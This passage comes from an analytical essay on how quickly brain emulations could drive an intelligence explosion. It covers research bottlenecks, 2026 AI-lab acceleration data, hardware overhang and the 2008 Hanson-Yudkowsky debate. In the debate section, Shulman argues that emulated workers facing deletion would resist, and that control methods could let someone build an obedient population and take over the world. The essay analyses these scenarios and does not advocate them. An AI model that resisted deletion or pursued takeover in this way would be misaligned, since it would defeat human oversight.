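Emulations would largely avoid the first bottleneck. Nobody would have to train an emulated engineer from scratch, and operators could move one to a better program within minutes of deciding to trust that program. The second bottleneck would remain for any research that needs large computations. It would also be harder to manage, because the researchers would run on the same computers as their experiments, and a laboratory that sped up its researchers would have less computing power left for testing.

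*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, models the process in more detail. Its main inputs are the initial speed-up from automating research, the returns to software research, the distance to the limits of software, and how much extra researchers add when they work in parallel. All four would matter for emulations too. However, Davidson and Houlden say that both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so the second paper does not independently confirm that returns are high enough. The estimates also concern algorithms that people designed. An emulation program has to preserve a particular brain, so there may be fewer ways to improve the program.

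### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

AI companies already use AI for part of their research, which gives some evidence about whether speeding up part of the process speeds up the whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. But OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate would become bottlenecks and computing power would also limit progress.

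That month, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and the computing power allocated to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of what this freed. This suggests that the researchers had plenty of other experiments they wanted to run, and that a shortage of computing power, not only of ideas, was limiting their work.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) found that in October, agents completed unaided 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

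Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reached a more negative conclusion about the company's own research. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and reported that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved.

Eight weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. That is a much weaker condition than Good's loop and is compatible with the October finding. If the work is getting harder, AI could contribute a great deal just by keeping progress at its usual pace. Hanson made a similar point about computers and chip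 engineers in 1998. But Kavukcuoglu also linked the improvement to faster releases, so the pace may have begun to change.

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an evaluation by METR, which tests AI systems. Anthropic's overall progress in capabilities doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, as measured by an internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Staff informally reported that their tools had made researchers twelve times as productive. METR noted that the public version of the evaluation left out most of the evidence it had found most informative.

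The two figures fit O'Shei's argument that faster coding moves the bottleneck to computing time and testing. If researchers became twelve times as productive but progress only doubled, then the tools could not shorten about 45% of the original work. Even infinitely fast researchers would then make progress only 2.2 times as fast as before. If researchers actually became three times as productive, that share would be 25%, and progress could become at most four times as fast. This is a rough calculation from an informal estimate, and it ignores any growth in Anthropic's computing power. If that power grew, the real share would be higher.

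Naam had already made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In November, he compared company data with popular forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He calculated that forecasts based on benchmarks put the length of task that AI can do with 80% reliability at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is good evidence against the forecasts, but weaker evidence against a runaway. When *f* is 1.5, the first doubling takes two years and the second a year and a half, so the early stages of a runaway would look quite ordinary.

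An emulation of an engineer who was good at both monitoring training runs and working on the code that runs the finished model would be good at both, unlike these agents. It could also plan research, which OpenAI's researchers rarely delegate to agents. Emulations would therefore remove the bottlenecks caused by gaps in the agents' abilities, so the modest acceleration at AI companies may understate how much emulations could speed up research. But the shortage of computing power would remain and would probably be worse, which would partly offset this gain.

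A better algorithm can make the next AI agent better at research as well as able to run on less compute, so it may find improvements that its predecessor would have missed. Unaltered emulations would lack this advantage, because a better emulation program only runs the same engineer faster. The engineer would keep learning, but would have to find every later improvement, however difficult, with the same underlying ability.

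## How sudden the change would be, with and without upgrades

The doubling model starts with engineers who run at human speed. But the first emulations might run a thousand times faster than people or a hundred times slower, and there might be one of them or a million. Their speed and number depend on how much computing power exists when someone first gets an emulation to work, and largely determine whether the takeoff is hard or soft.

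### Which technology comes last

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning images a whole brain in enough detail to show its connections. Translation turns the images into a model. This requires software to trace each cell and knowledge of how each type of cell behaves. Simulation runs the model and mostly needs computing power.

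These technologies advance for different reasons. Computers improve whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain, because consumers and businesses buy them. Progress in microscopes depends more on research budgets. Hardly anyone outside emulation needs to infer what a synapse does from an image of it, so Sandberg and Bostrom found progress on this the hardest to forecast. A rich project could buy more microscopes and processors, but it couldn't be sure of making the discoveries in neuroscience it still needed.

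If computing power is the last requirement to be met, scientists will already know how to scan and model brains, and will have practised on animals. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a person, so by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates a mouse emulation would become affordable 11 to 19 years before a human one. The first human emulation would appear when some project could barely pay for it, and it might run slowly. If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, computers will keep getting cheaper until it is ready, so the first project to succeed could run many emulations, or very fast ones, almost immediately.

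This argument began as one about AI. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examined the claim that cheap computing power would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. Sandberg summarised their conclusion in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and later progress can be only as fast as hardware growth. If software is the obstacle, computers will have improved far beyond what the AI needs by the time it arrives, a surplus Sandberg called a "hardware overhang". Optimists about software should therefore expect an early, gentle takeoff and pessimists a late, sharp one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth one. Salamon (2011) likewise noted that if software is the bottleneck, the first human-level AIs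 may run far faster than humans.

Sandberg added that the hardware overhang also applies to emulations if slow progress in neuroscience delays them. He suggested that faster work on scanning might produce emulations earlier, while hardware was still scarce.

The argument depends on computing continuing to get cheaper during the wait. If chips stopped improving in 2040, a breakthrough in 2080 would bring little more overhang than one in 2045. The surplus hardware would also already be in use, so an emulation project would have to outbid its owners. These two factors could make the overhang smaller than computer price trends suggest, but neither would eliminate it.

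Emulation might also arrive abruptly because, as a comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* points out, engineers would in effect be stealing a finished technology. If an advanced civilisation kept its inventions in a locked room, small improvements in lock-picking would yield nothing for years and then everything at once. Similarly, a nearly accurate copy of a brain might be useless until a slight improvement made it an experienced adult.

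In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate how likely each order is by randomly generating 100,000 possible futures. In each one, a project with a computing budget of $1 million to $1 billion succeeds once all the technologies are ready.

| Last to arrive | Share of futures | What society would notice beforehand | Emulations that $1 million could run at the start |
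|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | Working emulations of smaller animals | 0.001 to 1 |
| Neuroscience | 35% | Perhaps a long period with no apparent progress | Often up to 1,000, sometimes billions |
| Scanning | 8% | Not estimated, but most emulations might come from a few scanned brains | Often up to 1,000, sometimes billions |

Sandberg chose $1 million because emulations start to compete with human workers at about that price. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation could cost up to a thousand times as much, and its energy bill might also be enormous.

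The shares are not reliable. When Sandberg used another set of historical computer prices, computing came last in only 32% of the futures and neuroscience in 51%. He described many of the inputs as his own guesses. The range in the table's last column is more informative because it shows how much the start could vary, from soft to hard, even when one person makes all the guesses.

### The 2008 exchange

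*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008, including guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller, about whether machine intelligence would "foom", meaning improve itself extremely quickly. For several days the argument was about emulations.

Hanson opened with "Emulations Go Foom". He thought dozens of groups would try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and that most would fail within a decade. When one group had an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, he expected its nearest rival to be no more than about a year behind, because he couldn't imagine many different ways of doing it. He expected the leader to cut costs easily by the first few orders of magnitude and then find further cuts much harder. Sales would begin when an emulation cost less than a skilled worker,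 but regulators and customers might take months or years to accept it. The world economy would settle into a faster growth rate, with no single group in charge, though he allowed that an even faster growth mode might follow within a few years.

Yudkowsky replied that this was not a Singularity in Vinge's sense or Good's, writing that "it's just more of the same but faster". But he doubted that emulations would remain without upgrades. He wrote that any technology that could make them a thousand times cheaper to run without driving them insane "is powerful enough to upgrade the uploads".

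Hanson answered that the savings would be relative to a first emulation that probably contained far more detail than it needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of the electrical behaviour inside each neuron would take 10²² operations per second, and a model with much simpler neurons 10¹⁸. If the simpler model were good enough, engineers could cut the computation ten-thousandfold by leaving out detail. They would have to test which details mattered, but they wouldn't have to know how the brain thinks. Yudkowsky's inference is much stronger for further savings, which would require replacing the brain's methods with better ones. His claim was also conditional, and in the same comment he listed the difficulty of modifying a brain without superhuman intelligence among the disadvantages of emulations.

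Shulman's "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" starts at the moment when running a copy of one of the project's own engineers becomes cheaper than hiring another person. Until then, a few thousand people of mixed ability have been making good progress. Now the project can have as many engineers as its hardware will run, all of them copies of its best. Shulman let *s* be the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, which depends on *s*. Then

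d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

Suppose 2,000 people have worked for five years, so *s* is 10,000. If the project has hardware for 100 emulated engineers, they add 5% to its staff, and the next 10,000 researcher-years of work take nearly five more years. With hardware for a million, the same work takes less than four days, even if nothing the engineers discover makes emulations cheaper. The project could also use that hardware to run a thousand engineers a thousand times faster. Each would then have about ten subjective years to work, which is a more believable way to do research than giving a million people less than four days.

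In Shulman's equation, ten times more hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner but does not change the kind of growth. With any amount of hardware, growth is exponential if *e* rises in proportion to *s*, and there is a runaway if *e* rises faster than that by some fixed power. Shulman therefore overstated his case when he claimed that steady doubling would require a very specific relation between *e* and *s*, a different one for each value of *h*, and that ten times more hardware would turn it into an immediate explosion. People living through the change would still care a great deal whether it took ten years or one. The recent argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* has much the same structure, with AI researchers in place of emulated ones.

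Shulman thought a government could get the hardware by taking over much of its country's server capacity. A private firm could have fast emulations write music, games and books, sell them online without revealing who made them, and spend the income on computing.

Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a profitable product gives a firm money, but others have money too. When the firm uses an engineer for its own research, it gives up the rent it could have charged for that engineer, so the labour is not really cheap. Yudkowsky answered that the leader would get its researchers at cost while everyone else paid the market price. Miller noted that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that only the firm would know how to make affordable emulations, so its research spending would achieve far more than anyone else's, and selling the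 technology early would give up that advantage.

Hanson is right about the cost of labour in an open market, but Shulman's firm would have a strong reason to stay out of the market for a while. How much that matters depends on the overhang, meaning how much spare hardware already exists when uploading first works. If the firm has enough to run a hundred uploaded engineers, a year's lead gives it a hundred engineer-years of work, which a rival could soon match. If it has enough for a million, the same lead gives it a million engineer-years. Hanson's estimate that a lead would last at most a year is therefore reassuring only if hardware is scarce.

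Miller's post "Billion Dollar Bots" described a scenario in which hardware is scarce at first. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, enough to prove that its emulation worked. The emulation might think at a tenth of human speed. The proof would convince everyone, years in advance, that cheap emulations would arrive within their lifetimes. But Miller expected the United States and China to spend those years racing each other and neglecting safety.

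In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman argued that even Hanson's slower economy could end suddenly. Its workers would earn barely enough to rent their hardware, so they would lose it whenever someone trained a better worker. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer, Alice, all expert in one programming language. When a new language replaced it, copies of another programmer, Bob, would outbid them, and the Alices would face deletion together. Shulman doubted that they would submit, and many other emulations would have reason to resist with them. If their owners could force them to submit, someone could use the same methods to build an obedient population and take over the world.

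Hanson replied in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" that many poor societies have accepted early death and extreme inequality without becoming totalitarian. Owners could offer obsolete workers a slow retirement in a cheap virtual world, phase in replacements gradually, or train copies of each person in several skills so they didn't all become obsolete at once. Shulman agreed that such measures could sustain Hanson's society, but said this supported his own point that powerful methods of control existed. Hanson answered that repossessing hardware and checking a worker's record for peacefulness fall far short of what a world dictatorship would need. However, his own list included testing emulations in simulated revolts, which no employer today can do. Shulman said he had a detailed model of how such a takeover would happen, but would need several more posts to explain it.

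Each side made small concessions. Hanson accepted that projects can keep some secrets, that some early emulations would be ideologues, and that one could imagine how "an economically powerful Stalin" might run such a project. Yudkowsky remarked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed and concluded that most fooms may be slow, so anyone predicting a fast one needs a specific argument for it. Shulman's hardware argument is one, but it works only if the computers already exist.

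### Four kinds of takeoff

The effect of upgrades on the length of a takeoff also depends on hardware. Suppose that transforming the world takes ten million person-years of research, followed by two calendar years of construction that can't be sped up, and that hardware does not improve. A trillion dollars buys a million emulations at human speed if computing power was the last technology needed for emulation, or a billion if it wasn't.

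Four populations could do the research:

- Unmodified copies are as productive as ordinary researchers.
- Selected copies, made from very able people at their best moments, are three times as productive.
- Upgraded emulations begin as unmodified copies, spend a million person-years finding an upgrade, and are then ten times as productive.
- Emulations that build a different AI spend five million person-years on it. The AI does as much research as they do with a ten-thousandth of the computing, which is the smallest gap between the estimates for uploads and other AI that Sotala cites.

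| Who does the research | Takeoff with a million emulations | Takeoff with a billion emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified copies | 12 years | 2 years and 4 days |
| Selected copies | 5 years and 4 months | 2 years and 1 day |
| Upgraded emulations | 4 years | 2 years and 18 hours |
| A different AI | 7 years | 2 years and 2 days |

All the inputs are invented, and the order within each column could easily change. For example, the new AI would be the fastest route in both columns if it took only half a million person-years to design. The difference between the columns depends less on the exact inputs. When computing is scarce, thinking takes up most of the takeoff, so an upgrade shortens the takeoff by years. When computing is plentiful, even unmodified copies finish thinking in days, so an upgrade saves almost no time unless the improved minds find a quicker way to build things.

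The table also assumes that unmodified copies can solve every problem if they work for long enough. If one of the problems needs a better mind, the transformation can't be completed without an upgrade. Upgrading would then let the takeoff go further, regardless of its effect on the pace.

Coordination would seriously limit the unmodified copies. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing up their work and combining the results. In the past, the limit has usually been the number of researchers, but if a billion appeared in a week, it could quickly become the means of organising them.

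Selection has the same limits, and the severalfold gain that Shulman estimated comes only once. The gain needs no new science, so it would come early and could shorten a takeoff considerably when hardware is scarce, but it would do little to extend one.

Upgrades have to be found and tested. If a test of research ability takes five subjective years, an emulation running a thousand times faster than a person completes it in under two days, while one running at a tenth of human speed needs fifty years. If computing is scarce, the first emulations would therefore be poor subjects for experiments. Upgrades would save the most time in that world, but a project would probably have to wait for cheaper hardware before it could develop them.

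For emulations that build a different AI, the main uncertainty is how hard that AI is to design. In 2008, Shulman asked Hanson to imagine studying for a hundred years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a person. He asked whether Hanson would really be unable to build a superhuman AI within a month. The copies would do about 83 million person-years of work in that month, and they could experiment on working brains. Hanson, who had worked in AI, expected these problems to be "very hard to crack", though he conceded that such a wealthy society might solve them.

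A shortage of computing for experiments could slow this route too, a possibility that *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula that economists use for two inputs that cannot fully replace each other. If labour *L* and computing *K* both start at 1 and have equal weight, the pace of progress is

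(½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ is negative if each input needs the other. With ρ at −0.2, a thousand times more labour makes progress about ten times faster, and a million times more makes it about 24 times faster. Unlimited labour brings it to 32 times, close to the limit of about 30 that Forethought gives.

In this formula, a superintelligent researcher counts as a large amount of ordinary labour, so upgrades hit the same limit as copies. That seems too pessimistic about upgrades, because a better researcher can choose more informative experiments and might need far fewer of them. But if the formula is roughly right, emulations would speed up AI research by tens of times, not thousands, until they had more computers.

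### Where brain emulation stands

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for large scanning facilities were the factors most likely to hold emulation back. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that scientists had since made substantial progress in recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and running models. But it concluded that the main barrier is now a lack of good experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms". Nobody had yet recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons.

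Brain emulation is furthest along for animals with small brains. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, models of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, reproduce specific behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, reproduce the known activity of some circuits. The report calls it increasingly plausible that scientists could faithfully capture a brain of under a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most.

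A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a human brain has about a million times as many as a fly's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a map of part of a mouse's visual cortex and its activity. The map, published in 2025, covers about a cubic millimetre, or roughly 1/400 of the mouse's brain.

Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping all the connections in a mouse brain. Taking the images would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people check the computer's tracing of the cells would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a total cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030, which depends on automating nearly all the checking. That would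 bring the cost of mapping a human brain close to the paper's budget of $100 billion, or just over $1 per neuron.

Even a perfect map of a brain would not be an emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* distinguishes scanning a particular brain from "functionalization", which is roughly turning the scan into a working model. Biologists published a map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but forty years later, models of the worm still reproduce only some of what it does.

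Whether a hardware overhang already exists depends on how much detail an emulation needs. A cluster of 100,000 modern AI chips performs roughly 10²⁰ operations per second. On paper, that is enough for a hundred human emulations with simple neurons, but only a hundredth of one if the model has to include the electrical behaviour inside each cell. Moving data between the chips would reduce both figures. Hardware is already ahead of the neuroscience if simple neurons are enough. If emulations need the extra detail, hardware could still be the last requirement to be met, but not if collecting the brain data took another thirty years and chips kept improving.

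On the whole, this evidence favours the sharper kind of takeoff. The remaining obstacles are mostly in data and neuroscience, while companies are already building enormous amounts of computing for AI.

### If AI gets there first

Hanson's 2008 scenario assumed emulations "without other forms of machine intelligence", which now looks unlikely. AI agents already do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, while no one has emulated even a mouse.

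If AI becomes able to do most research before emulation works, it could speed up emulation as well. Tracing and checking neurons is largely a job for software, and it accounts for most of the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain. Imaging the tissue under microscopes would still take time. In that case, emulations would result from the takeoff rather than cause it, and they would arrive in a world that already had other fast, copyable researchers.

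Emulations would also have to compete with AI for hardware. If an emulation needs ten thousand times as much computing as an AI that does the same work, its owner would usually earn more by running the AI. Even a large hardware overhang might then lead to very few emulations. People might still want them for other reasons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers whether emulations could provide "trusted human cognition" while people are developing superintelligence. An unmodified copy would be better for that purpose than an upgraded one, because an upgrade might change the values that made the person trustworthy.

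AI agents are the closest thing we have to a population of emulated researchers, but they are a poor test of what speed and numbers can do without upgrades. Companies replace the model behind their agents with a better one every few months, so the agents get faster, more numerous and more capable at the same time.
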